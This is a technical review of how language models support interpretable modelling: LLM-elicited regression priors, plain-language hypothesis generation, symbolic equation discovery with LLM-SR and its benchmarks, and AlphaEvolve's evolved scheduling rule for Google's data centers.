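The paper compared nine ways of choosing interactions, seven of them variants of its own method, on 79 datasets. Its main variant had an average rank of 3.5 on regression tasks and 3.1 on classification tasks, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST, the standard method (lower is better). Ranks don't show how much accuracy improved, and the choice of method mattered less as the model included more interactions. Unlike FAST, the new method can also pick interactions among three features, but these are harder to read because their effect doesn't fit on a single flat plot.

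TabPFN only suggests which interactions to include, and the additive model learns their shapes from the data. A bad suggestion therefore wastes a term and may add some noise, but it can't force a false pattern into the model.

### First guesses for coefficients

A language model can also say what it expects a coefficient to be. In Bayesian regression this expectation is a prior, with a mean m and an uncertainty τ, and the method combines it with the data. If the data alone give an estimate b with standard error s, the result for a single coefficient is

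(b/s² + m/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

Suppose the estimate from the data is 0.1, with a standard error of 0.2, and the language model's estimate is 0.4. If the language model's stated uncertainty is also 0.2, the combined estimate is halfway between the two, at 0.25. If the stated uncertainty is 0.1, the combined estimate moves to 0.34, so an overconfident guess can outweigh the data.

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested priors elicited from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On 18 outside datasets, with 20 training examples, they compared Gemini's priors with the best conventional prior centered on zero. Gemini's priors clearly reduced the error on six datasets, by 1.7% to 7.4%. They increased it on four, by 8.8% to 57%, and made little difference on the other eight. Two of the four datasets with increased error were synthetic, with descriptions that didn't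 match how the data arose, so a careful user might have avoided them. Even so, these priors can increase the error much more than they can reduce it.

The language models' guesses are wrong partly because they tend to report a feature's effect on its own, while a regression coefficient measures its effect with the other features held fixed. For instance, houses with more bedrooms usually cost more, but mainly because they are larger. Among houses with the same floor area, an extra bedroom may add little to the price. This confusion accounted for 97% of the squared error in the guesses for a dataset of California house prices.

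Asking a language model for the same coefficient repeatedly doesn't improve the estimate. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and models from different companies, and an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. If an analyst treats 20 answers as independent, the combined uncertainty falls from 0.4 to about 0.09, but the estimate is no more accurate. The stated uncertainties were unreliable even before they were combined. Depending on the dataset, the 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients.

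Zou and Liu therefore recommend ignoring the stated uncertainty. One alternative is to choose the τ that makes the observed data most probable, so that τ grows and the guesses count for less when they fit badly. On an air-quality dataset, this reduced the harm from 17.5% to 4.3%. Another is to mix the language model's prior with a weak one centered on zero and use the data to adjust the balance between them. Across 40 tests on outside data, the mixture was never more than 7.5% worse than the better of the two priors. A simple rule that either used or discarded the guesses was up to 13.9% worse, and it used the harmful air-quality guesses every time.

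### Memorized datasets

These results would be weaker evidence if the language models had already seen the test data. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt (2024) found that language models had memorized many popular tables word for word and predicted better on datasets from their training data than on datasets released later. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Bordt and Nori (2024) also identified cases where a model could reproduce a dataset's important statistics but not its rows. A language model could therefore give an excellent prior for a famous dataset but not for a new one.

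Memorization mainly distorts the reported scores, because memorized test answers raise them without helping to predict new cases. Memorized facts about what makes houses expensive are still useful for predicting the price of a new house. LLM-FE's main results come from well-known public datasets, so its gains could partly reflect memorization.

As with CLIPPER, hiding the feature names can't separate memory of the data from general knowledge, because without the names Claude Opus 4.7 guessed zero for every coefficient. Data newer than the model make a better test. Zou and Liu collected 1,434 New York home sales from May and June 2026, after Gemini was trained. With 20 training examples, Gemini's guesses gave an error 5.8% lower than the best conventional prior did. The advantage fell to 2.2% with 50 examples and disappeared with 100.

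They also wrote three problems based on known formulas, such as the drop in pressure along a pipe, but left the formulas out of the prompts. Gemini got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and gave exactly zero to every irrelevant one, though its magnitudes were inaccurate. The unpublished kidney and lymphoma records are further evidence that the advice doesn't depend on memorized rows. But the gains on unseen data are mostly modest and depend on having few examples.

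### When the data are wrong too

All of these safeguards check the advice against the data, so they can't detect a bias that the data share. If discrimination has lowered house prices in some neighborhoods, both the sales records and the language model's training text may reflect it. The prior and the data will then agree, and the method will give the prior more weight. Zou and Liu warn against using such priors for coefficients that matter for fairness unless an expert has reviewed the language model's stated reasons.

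The safeguards can also reject good advice. A language model might correctly predict that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but given enough of the misleading hospital records used to train the pneumonia model, all of these methods would fit the records instead.

When a language model disagrees with a small statistical model, showing the disagreement to a person can be more useful than letting the language model change the small one. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues gave GPT-4 the curves of an additive model that predicts death from pneumonia. One curve showed the risk falling at very high levels of creatinine, which usually indicate failing kidneys. GPT-4 called this counterintuitive and suggested that there might be too few such patients to learn from, or that they had received more aggressive care. A clinician rated the response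 as accurate and potentially useful. GPT-4 could not change the model, so a doctor could check the explanation before deciding whether to correct the curve.

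## What happens when the rules are written in ordinary language and a model applies them?

Suppose genuine hotel reviews mention particular rooms more often than fake ones. "The review names a specific room" would then be a useful rule, but it is hard to write as code. A text pattern can find "room 1204" but will miss "the corner suite above the kitchen". A language model can recognize both, so the rule can stay in plain English if a model applies it to every review. The large model is then still needed at run time, as it is when it scores messages for urgency.

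### HypoGeniC's loop

*Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HypoGeniC, in which a language model proposes such rules, called hypotheses, from labeled examples. The method borrows a strategy from the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, mostly using hypotheses that have done well but also trying ones it has hardly tested.

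```
show the language model a few labeled examples and ask for hypotheses
for each training example:
    take the k hypotheses with the highest rewards
    have the model predict the label using each one, and update its reward
    if too many of them are wrong, add the example to a pool
    when the pool holds 10 examples:
        ask the model for new hypotheses based on them
        keep the hypotheses with the highest rewards and empty the pool
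```

The reward for a hypothesis is

accuracy so far + α √(ln t / n)

where n is the number of examples it has been tried on, t is the number processed so far, and α sets how much to favor untested hypotheses. Suppose α is 0.5 and t is 100. A hypothesis that was right on 70% of 80 examples has a reward of 0.82. One that was right on 60% of only 10 examples has a reward of 0.94, so it ranks higher for the next test. If its accuracy stays at 60%, its reward will soon fall below the other's.

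People do about as well as chance at spotting fake hotel reviews. Claude 2.1 was right 51.0% of the time with three examples in its prompt and 75.3% with HypoGeniC's hypotheses. RoBERTa, a small network trained on 200 labeled reviews, reached 84.0%. But on reviews from other cities and websites, RoBERTa fell to 73.0%, while Claude with hypotheses scored 74.7%. The main HypoGeniC scores are the best results from many settings, so they are probably somewhat too high.

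Some of HypoGeniC's hypotheses agree with earlier research, such as the hypothesis that fake reviews are more emotional. Another, that mentioning future travel plans is a sign of honesty, conflicts with an earlier study of individual words that linked "future" to fake reviews. Both could be right, since "future" also occurs in complaints about never staying at the hotel again.

A successor, described in *Literature Meets Data* (2024), also gives the language model summaries of research papers. Revising the hypotheses with these summaries raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fake reviews from 75.2% to 77.8%. On one set of human and AI-written stories, the same revision lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 55.3%, probably because the papers contained little about signs of AI writing that a reader could spot. Keeping hypotheses from the data and from the papers side by side gave 83.0% accuracy on those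 stories.

In both systems, the language model reads the hypotheses with the text and chooses the label itself, so it may ignore the hypotheses. On a task of picking the more persuasive of two texts, GPT-4o-mini was right 81.2% of the time with no hypotheses and 82.2% with HypoGeniC's, so someone who read those hypotheses would learn little about how the model chose.

### Prompts arranged in a tree

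Language models make more mistakes when one prompt contains many rules and exceptions. In *Large Language Models Are Interpretable Learners*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) therefore spread the rules over a tree of short prompts, which they call an LLM-based Symbolic Program. When the task is to identify creatures in pictures, for example, the first prompt has rules for every creature and gives a provisional answer. If that answer is "creature 2", the picture goes to a second prompt, which can correct the answer using rules written from only the training pictures that the first prompt had labelled creature 2.

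To build the tree, a language model summarizes the differences between labeled examples as rules. The algorithm then sorts the training examples by the answers these rules give and extends the branch with the most errors. Most finished trees reach an answer within three prompts.

Wang and colleagues tested the trees on creatures from Palworld, a game released after the models' training data ended. The trees were right 96.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the best method that put everything in one prompt. On written descriptions of similar bird species, the trees' accuracy was only 61% to 80%, though they had the highest accuracy on four of the six groups.

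### Yes-or-no questions with weights

A language model can also answer questions about a text without choosing the label. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 writes ten yes-or-no features, such as "contains explicit sadness or loss markers". It then marks each feature as present or absent in every training text, and logistic regression learns a weight for each feature.

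Next, the model receives information on which classes the regression confused, how often each feature occurs in each class, and how accuracy changes when each feature is left out. It keeps the most useful features and replaces the others. The new set is kept only if its cross-validated accuracy is higher. The cycle runs 15 times.

| Task | Features written once | Evolved features | Direct prompting |
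|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotions in comments (7 classes) | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk (2 classes) | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |
| Average | 60.9% | 63.8% | 59.7% |

Evolution raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on average. Each test set had only about 100 cases, so a single accuracy figure could easily be off by 5 points, and averaging over three splits of the data only partly fixes this. The gain on emotions is the most convincing, and most of it came from the first revision.

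On credit risk, direct prompting was no better than chance, with 50.7% accuracy on two equally common classes. Haiku called about 80% of applicants risky, and did so almost as often for safe applicants as for risky ones. Butler and colleagues say that overall accuracy hides this bias and only a check of each class reveals it. That check does show what went wrong, but the overall accuracy was already low enough to signal a problem.

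This case is weaker evidence about plain-English rules than it seems. The credit data are numbers, and the evolved features are thresholds such as "Number Of Satisfactory Trades < 15", which one line of code could apply without a language model. Direct prompting also used no labeled examples, while the regression used 400. Butler and colleagues didn't compare their method with a conventional model fitted to the original columns. It is also unclear how much evolution contributed, because 2 of the 10 original credit features survived according to the paper's text, but 7 did according to its diagram.

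A lender could use the features, answers and weights to tell an applicant why it refused a loan, as US law requires. But as with the urgency scores, nobody can see how the model arrived at its answers. The most heavily weighted credit feature has a weight of 0.65, so one wrong answer changes the odds by a factor of e^0.65, or about 1.9. Butler and colleagues tell the model to write features that it can check directly, without subjective judgment, but the evolved features for emotions include rhetorical questions and sarcasm, which people often disagree about.

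### Do different readers apply a rule in the same way?

Zhou and colleagues took hypotheses that GPT-3.5 had written about fake reviews and had three models apply them. Claude 2.1 was right on 75.3% of reviews, Mixtral on 62.0% and GPT-3.5 on 57.3%. Since each review is either genuine or fake, Claude and GPT-3.5 must have given different answers on at least 18% of the reviews. They could have disagreed on many more, because two models that are both 65% accurate can disagree on up to 70% of cases. On two other tasks, predicting which headline or which tweet would be more popular, the choice of model changed accuracy by at most 6 points.

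In a larger comparison, rules often worked best for the model that wrote them. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had four models write rules, called hypotheses, for seven real tasks and apply one another's.

| Model that wrote the rules | Accuracy when it applied them | Accuracy when other models did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.3% | 64.5% to 69.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78.0% | 64.7% to 74.4% |
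| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.2% | 66.1% to 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled Llama 70B) | 74.9% | 65.7% to 75.0% |

One likely reason is that the loop scores a hypothesis by the predictions its own model makes with it. The loop therefore keeps wordings that this model interprets usefully, even if another reader would interpret them differently. Replacing the model that applies the rules can then change the classifier even if the rules stay the same. An organization that has approved such rules would need to retest them whenever it updates the model.

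Rewording a rule might have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues tried three paraphrases of the prompt that asks a model to write rules, and the accuracy of the resulting trees changed by only a few points. That is reassuring about how the trees are built, but the experiment didn't test the effect of rewording a finished rule, for example to make it clearer.

People can follow at least some of these rules. Wang and colleagues gave the trees that GPT-4V had written for Palworld to people, who identified 90.4% of the creatures, compared with 95.7% when a model applied the trees. With ProtoTree, an older method that looks for example patches in an image, people identified 72.7%. People's scores varied widely, averaging 75%, give or take 25 points, on one group of creatures. The rules also described visible features of cartoon creatures, which are easier to agree on than whether a review sounds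 sincere.

### Searching larger collections

HypoGeniC runs a language model on every training example, which gets expensive. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use one only near the end. Their method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps:

1. Software converts each text to an embedding and trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild each embedding from only a few active features. This encourages each feature to correspond to one concept.
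2. The lasso picks the features that best predict the outcome, such as 20 of them.
3. GPT-4o compares texts that activate a feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and writes a sentence describing the difference. It does this three times for each feature, and the method keeps the sentence that best matches the feature.

This took 18 minutes and cost $1.29 on 114,000 speeches from the US Congress. HypoGeniC took nearly 10 hours and cost $11.02 on 20,000 of those speeches.

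The final hypothesis is the sentence, which never matches the feature exactly. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

S(sentence) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without each property)

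Precision here is how often the feature is active when the sentence applies, and recall is how often the sentence applies when the feature is active. Suppose S(feature) is 0.30, precision is 0.9, recall is 0.8, and both properties occur in 5% of texts. Then δ is 0.2/0.95, or 0.21, and the proof guarantees only that S(sentence) is at least 0.09. In the worst case, a sentence that describes a feature fairly well could still lose most of the feature's predictive value.

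Once GPT-4o has written the sentence, a language model can apply it to new texts without the autoencoder. This fits what Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position*, that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies similar features to AI models' responses and finds, for example, that Grok-4 asks users for more context much more often than GPT-5 does.

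### False discoveries

A language model can always produce a plausible sentence, so the hypotheses need testing on new data. Movva and colleagues generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets, had GPT-4o-mini apply them to held-out texts, and tested each set of 20 together in a regression. To pass, a hypothesis needed a p-value below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20). Of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, 45 passed, compared with 20 from HypoGeniC and at most 24 from any other method.

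If all 60 hypotheses were useless, we would expect only about 0.15 of them to pass, so chance explains almost none of the 45 that passed. Some of the 15 that failed may still be true, because the regression tests the hypotheses together, and a true one can fail if it largely repeats another. The 25% failure rate is therefore not a false-discovery rate.

A hypothesis can also pass the test and still mislead. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker in the congressional data was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled the Senate, and the majority party handles most of the procedure. The phrase probably indicates the majority party, so it could point to Democrats in a period when they controlled the Senate.

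*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by changing the second step of HypotheSAEs. Researchers name a variable, such as the time period, and the method accounts for it when selecting features. This helps only if researchers think of the right variable. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead guards against chance findings. It takes its concepts from an autoencoder trained on other texts, then formally tests many of them at once on the texts of interest.

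Some systems rely on a language model to check the hypotheses. The survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025) describes a system with five prompts, including one for proposing hypotheses and another for testing whether they are logically consistent. This check can remove nonsense, but not false hypotheses that are consistent.

Methods also miss true rules. To measure this, Liu and colleagues created datasets from rules they chose, such as "students with an A in math will be admitted". With one rule and no noise, the best model recovered 93.8% of the truth. This fell to 38.8% when the rules combined more than two features. The score doesn't penalize false hypotheses, so a method could propose dozens of them and still score well.

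Liu and colleagues also reversed the admission rules, so that students with an F in math got in. Most models could still find the simplest reversed rules, but the average score on the more complex versions was below 15%. The models were fairly small and dated from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. But a method that mainly finds rules that fit its model's training will be least useful when the true rules are surprising.

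### Do the hypotheses help people decide?

The published version of *Literature Meets Data* (2025) reports an experiment with 60 people recruited online. The researchers showed each person 14 texts and gave a randomly chosen group three hypotheses to use. The hypotheses raised accuracy at recognizing AI-written stories from 59% to 73%, and at recognizing fake hotel reviews by 7 percentage points.

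These are substantial gains for three sentences of advice. But the other group got no advice, so the experiment can't show whether these hypotheses are better than tips from an expert or a textbook. The researchers also chose the three hypotheses that had helped the language model most. People given an unselected list that included some false hypotheses might do worse.

The stories came from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, so advice for recognizing their style may not work on newer models. When the texts are about people, the rules may also repeat stereotypes. Zhou and colleagues warn that HypoGeniC has little protection against confirming a stereotype that the data seem to support. Someone given that stereotype as one of three helpful rules might apply it to everyone.

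## Can language models find scientific equations in data?

Symbolic regression is the search for formulas in data. Applying a formula to a new case takes only arithmetic, whereas a rule in plain English needs a language model to apply it each time. For example, anyone with a calculator can apply Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from the sun, even to planets discovered after Kepler's time.

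The search is hard because there are so many possible formulas. PySR, a widely used program that doesn't use a language model, represents each formula as a tree, with operations such as + and sin at the branching points and variables and constants at the ends. It keeps a population of these trees, changes them randomly, swaps parts between them, and favors trees that fit the data well without being too complex. PySR receives only columns of numbers, so it can't use the fact that one column is a temperature. Users can help by choosing which operations it may try. But as Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Think like a Scientist*, allowing too few operations rules out the true formula, and allowing too many makes the search intractable.

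### LLM-SR's loop

*LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose formulas. The prompt describes the problem and its variables in words. The model outputs a skeleton, an equation written as a Python function with placeholders for up to ten constants.

```
start with a simple linear equation
repeat about 2,500 times:
    pick two earlier equations, favoring accurate and short ones
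    show them to the language model and ask for four improved skeletons
    for each skeleton:
        have a numerical optimizer find the constants that best fit the data
        score = -(average squared error)
        save the equation if it beats the best one in its group
return the equation with the best score
```

The optimizer is usually BFGS, a standard algorithm that starts with all constants at 1 and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. LLM-SR keeps the saved equations in separate groups, as LLM-FE does. The loop is a kind of evolutionary search over code, and such a search also works for writing control policies.

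One of the test problems was an invented oscillator, an object that moves back and forth. Its acceleration depends on the time t, its position x and its velocity v:

acceleration = 0.3 sin(t) − 0.5v³ − xv − 5x·exp(0.5x)

The first term is an outside force, the next two depend on the velocity, and the last pulls the object back toward x = 0. With GPT-3.5 writing the skeletons, LLM-SR found the outside force early and the more complicated terms later. Its final equation corresponds to a skeleton like this:

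```
def acceleration(t, x, v, c):
    driving   = c[0] * sin(c[1] * t)
    damping   = c[2] * v**3 + c[3] * x * v
    restoring = c[4] * (1 - exp(c[5] * x))
    return driving - damping + restoring
```

With the constants 0.3, 1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 1, this becomes

acceleration = 0.3 sin(t) − 0.5v³ − xv + 5(1 − exp(x))

The first three terms are exactly right and the last is wrong. Yet the normalized error, which is the squared error divided by the variance of the true values, was only 0.0000002. (Always predicting the average would score 1.) Expanding both versions of the last term as power series shows why:

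true term: −5(x + x²/2 + x³/8 + …)

LLM-SR's term: −5(x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …)

The true term and LLM-SR's differ only from the x³ part onward. At x = 0.5 they are −3.21 and −3.24, but at x = 5 they are −305 and −737. The object stayed roughly between x = −2 and x = 2, and the error is so small that the object probably spent most of its time near the middle of that range.

The numerical optimizer was essential. When GPT-3.5 had to supply the constants itself, the error rose to 0.38, which fits the earlier finding that language models are better at ranking features than at supplying numbers. Without repeated revision, the error was 0.10. Removing the description of the problem raised the error only to about 0.00005, still below PySR's 0.0002, so LLM-SR's advantage over PySR on this problem didn't depend on knowing that the data came from an oscillator.

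### Fitting the data and finding the law

Researchers measure success in three ways. Numerical fit is the error on new data from the same range as the training data. Fit outside the training range is the error on data beyond that range, such as later times or higher temperatures. Symbolic accuracy is how often a method recovers the true formula, usually ignoring the values of its constants, and researchers can measure it only when they already know the formula.

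A formula can fit very well without being the true one. *L2G-SR* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x − x³/6, which is close to sin x when x is small. At x = 0.5 the two differ by less than 0.001, but at x = 3 they are −1.5 and 0.14. A formula can also have the right form but fit poorly. For example, exp(1.05x) has the same form as exp(x) but is 65% too high at x = 10.

Testing outside the training range catches many wrong formulas, but only if the test reaches values where they differ from the true one. LLM-SR's oscillator equation has a wrong term, yet it passed a test outside the training range with an error of 0.00004. The test used an earlier stretch of the same motion, starting from x = 0.5, where the wrong term is still nearly right.

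Sometimes the data contain too little information about a term for the method to find it. Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026) simulated lung tumors under chemotherapy and radiotherapy in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*. In their method, IGSR, a language model proposes terms, and software fits a weighted sum of them and keeps the six that reduce the error most. In 12 of 25 runs, IGSR found the same six true terms. It never found the seventh, which makes the effect of radiation grow with the square of the dose. The simulated doses went up to 2 gray, where this term is a fifth as large as the ordinary linear one. At 10 gray the two would be equal, so a formula without the squared term would predict only half of the radiation's effect.

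### A benchmark that resists recall

The usual test for symbolic regression is a set of about 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, which language models have probably memorized. When Shojaee and colleagues described two interfering light sources to a language model, the model's first answer, before any search, had the form of the textbook equation.

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore built *LLM-SRBench*, a set of 239 less familiar problems. For 111 of them, they solved a Feynman equation for a different variable. For example, the energy of an oscillator, E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x², becomes a formula for its mass, m = 4E / ((ω² + ω₀²)x²). They discarded results that were too long or that a small language model could guess without data. The other 128 combine standard terms from chemistry, biology, physics or materials science with invented ones. In one, the rate of a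 chemical reaction is −kA + c·cos(log(A + 1)), where A is a concentration and only the first term is standard chemistry.

This mostly prevented recall. Without any data, GPT-4o-mini got 7% of the rearranged equations right and almost none of the invented ones. The table compares LLM-SR with PySR on the full benchmark. A formula is "accurate" if its prediction is within 10% of the true value at every test point.

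| Problems | LLM-SR accurate | LLM-SR true formula | PySR accurate | PySR true formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged equations | 39.6% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 8.1% |
| Chemistry | 66.7% | 11.1% | 41.7% | 0% |
| Biology | 58.3% | 25.3% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Physics | 36.4% | 9.9% | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Materials | 88.3% | 20.2% | 68.0% | 0% |

The comparison somewhat favors LLM-SR, because each of its figures is the best result from three language models. With GPT-4o-mini alone, it recovered about 14% of all the invented formulas. A formula can also fit the data well without being the true one. On materials, 68% of PySR's formulas were accurate, but none matched the true formula.

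Invented terms keep a model from finding an equation by recalling it, but they also make scientific knowledge less useful. Chemists, for example, wouldn't expect a reaction rate to depend on the cosine of a logarithm. A method that does badly on equations with invented terms might do better on a real law that resembles known ones.

Numerical fit has since improved. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues reported that L2G-SR's formulas were within 1% of the true values on 68% to 100% of problems across the four sciences, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. LLM-SR reached 7% to 60% with the same model. L2G-SR includes a separate network, trained on millions of synthetic formulas, that uses the data to estimate how much a candidate's structure differs from that of the unknown true formula. In half of the rounds, L2G-SR revises the candidate with the smallest estimated difference, even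 if another fits the data better. This raised the share of physics problems with formulas within 1% from 74% to 89%.

These systems still recover the true formulas much less often. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) reports that its system, HarnessSR, reached a symbolic accuracy of 10.3% to 12.7% on the invented problems, depending on the language model. An earlier system, SR-Scientist, reached 7.0% to 8.8%. L2G-SR's formulas also differed in structure from the true ones, even in physics, where most of them fitted well.

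### Why do the scores differ so much between papers?

When *Learning to Design SR Solvers* tested LLM-SR on the invented problems, it scored 4.7% to 5.4%, below HarnessSR's 12.7%, though it had reached 14% in 2025. PySR scored 5.2%, up from less than 2% in the 2025 paper, so it no longer trailed LLM-SR.

One difference between the papers is which language model judged whether two formulas were equivalent, since equivalent formulas can look different. The 2025 paper used GPT-4o, and the 2026 paper used GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o agreed with human judges in 123 of 130 cases (94.6%), but even this error rate could distort the score when few formulas are correct. If only 10% are correct, 130 cases contain just 13 correct formulas, and seven mistakes could change the score by about half.

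The rules for judging equations also differ. For *LLM-ACES* (2026), which looks for systems of equations, the judge was Claude Opus 4.6, which ignored coefficients but required exponents to match. A system with two correct equations out of three scored 0.67. The structural distance that Huang and colleagues use treats x² and x³ as identical, so a method that often gets exponents wrong would do much better on that measure.

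Measures of numerical fit vary too. According to *RISR* (2026), LLM-SR's formulas were within 1% on 36% to 41% of problems but within 0.1% on only 14% to 18%. Under the original benchmark, a formula fails if it has a single bad point, which can easily happen where the true value is near zero and a tiny error is relatively large. Huang and colleagues discard the worst 5% of points for each formula. This prevents such isolated failures, but it could also hide a small region where the formula is badly wrong.

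The papers also use different language models and search budgets. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a 2026 review, calls equation discovery by language models "far from solved". But most recent scores come from models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do. Huang and colleagues say they chose small models because they had limited computing power. A stronger model still couldn't identify a term that has almost no effect on the data.

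### When is a language model better than PySR?

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (December 2025), Song, Lu and colleagues had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning search for the equations of nonlinear systems that change over time. The language models were substantially more accurate than PySR, especially outside the training range. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 improved fastest and ended with the lowest errors. These results measure how well the equations fit the data, so the equations that predicted best may still not be the true ones.

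Results on one of LLM-SR's original test problems, the growth of *E. coli* bacteria, suggest why the language models had this advantage. PySR's error was 0.04 within the training range but 1.01 outside it, no better than always predicting the average. LLM-SR with GPT-3.5 had errors of 0.02 within the range and 0.03 outside it. From early in the search, its equations had growth peaking at a particular temperature and acidity, as is standard in biology.

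A language model can't use much of this knowledge if nobody describes the variables. In *DIGEST*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested methods on two sets of formulas, 34 in all, and gave the methods only the numbers. The best conventional method recovered 93% of one set and 71% of the other, compared with 30% and 19% for the best existing method that used a language model. The language models were small and had limited search budgets, which probably explains part of the gap. Even so, there is little reason to start with LLM-SR when the columns have no meaningful names.

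A language model can also direct PySR instead of replacing it. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), a language model plans the search, and PySR builds the formulas and fits their constants. On the Feynman equations, the combination's predictions were within 10% of the true values 95.8% of the time on average, compared with 92.2% for PySR alone and 89.2% for LLM-SR. The results varied a lot between equations, so these differences are somewhat uncertain. The difference in token use is clearer. The combination used about 91,000 tokens per problem, while LLM-SR used 2.2 million. LLM-SR came last of the three on equations that language models have probably memorized, so recall doesn't guarantee a good score.

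### Using a discovered equation

Once chosen, an equation runs as a few lines of code at most, without the language model. A reader can check that its units match, that it predicts no growth from a population of zero, and that its predictions stay sensible at extreme values. An equation can pass these checks without being the true law. An approximation may be enough for predictions within the range of the data, as long as the software rejects inputs outside it.

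Equations can also be competitive with opaque models. On real patient records, Saveliev and colleagues predicted how quickly the body clears warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. IGSR's equation had a squared error of 0.57, compared with 0.76 for a recurrent neural network and 1.67 for boosted decision trees. But on a genetic dataset with 263 features, IGSR's error was about 50% higher than that of the opaque models.

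The genetic equation nevertheless led to an experiment. When a cell reads a gene, an enzyme called RNA polymerase II moves along the DNA and sometimes pauses. Saveliev and colleagues used IGSR to predict how strongly it pauses at each site. Biologists were unsure what methylation, a chemical marking on DNA, does within genes. In the resulting equation, methylation had a negative effect overall, which suggested that it suppresses pausing there.

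The researchers treated human colon cancer cells with a drug that removes methylation. In both repetitions of the experiment, pauses became more frequent and stronger, as the equation predicted. The drug may affect cells in other ways too, so the result supports the hypothesis but doesn't settle it. The experiment also tested only the direction of one effect, not the equation's other terms or exact numbers. IGSR found the methylation effect in only 7 of 10 runs on the original data, so a single run could have missed it. Saveliev and colleagues describe the equation as an interpretable approximation that suggests hypotheses, not as the exact mechanism.

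## How do language models write control policies and simulators for agents?

A language model can write a programmatic policy, which is code that chooses an agent's actions directly. It can also write a code world model, which simulates the environment so that a separate planning program can try out actions before choosing one. Researchers usually search for both kinds of program in much the same way that LLM-SR searches for equations.

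### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, a Google system from 2023, used small language models to repeatedly rewrite a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, and kept the versions that scored best. It needed millions of samples. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), edits files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, though from stronger models.

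To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The system then runs this loop:

```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    pick a program from the database, plus a few others as inspiration
    show them to the language model with their scores
    ask for edits to the first program
    run the edited program and score it
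    save it in the database with its score
return the program with the best score
```

Novikov and colleagues got clearly worse results on both problems they tried when they put the same original program in every prompt instead of building on earlier programs.

The loop can only find programs that score well, so it doesn't work for tasks that software can't score. The score doesn't reward readability unless someone adds it as a criterion. AlphaEvolve users can do this by having a language model grade each program for simplicity.

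### A scheduling rule for Google's data centers

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has free processors, no new job can use those processors. An early version of AlphaEvolve evolved a new rule for choosing machines from the one that Borg already used. Novikov and colleagues print the whole function, which amounts to three lines:

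```
c = CPU the job needs    / CPU free on the machine
m = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine
score = -(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Borg favors the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule avoids machines where the job would use up one resource much faster than the other.

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
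|---|---|---|---|
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 20 CPUs, 10 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 |

The job would leave the last machine with 18 CPUs but only 2 GB of memory free, a combination few other jobs could use. The rule ranks the emptier of the two balanced machines higher.

A reader can also see that the function would crash on a job that needed no memory, because it divides by both c and m. The original code calls the two shares "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual", although they measure what the job would take, not what would remain. Someone who trusted the names would conclude that the rule prefers machines with little left over, which is the opposite of what it does.

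The engineers developed the rule in a simulator of Google's data centers and tested it on more recent workloads before using it everywhere. On average, it recovers otherwise idle capacity equal to 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), adds that the rule had already been in use for over a year.

Google chose this code over a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. Novikov and colleagues say the code performed better, without giving figures, and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The code only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a mistake in it can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine that is too small.

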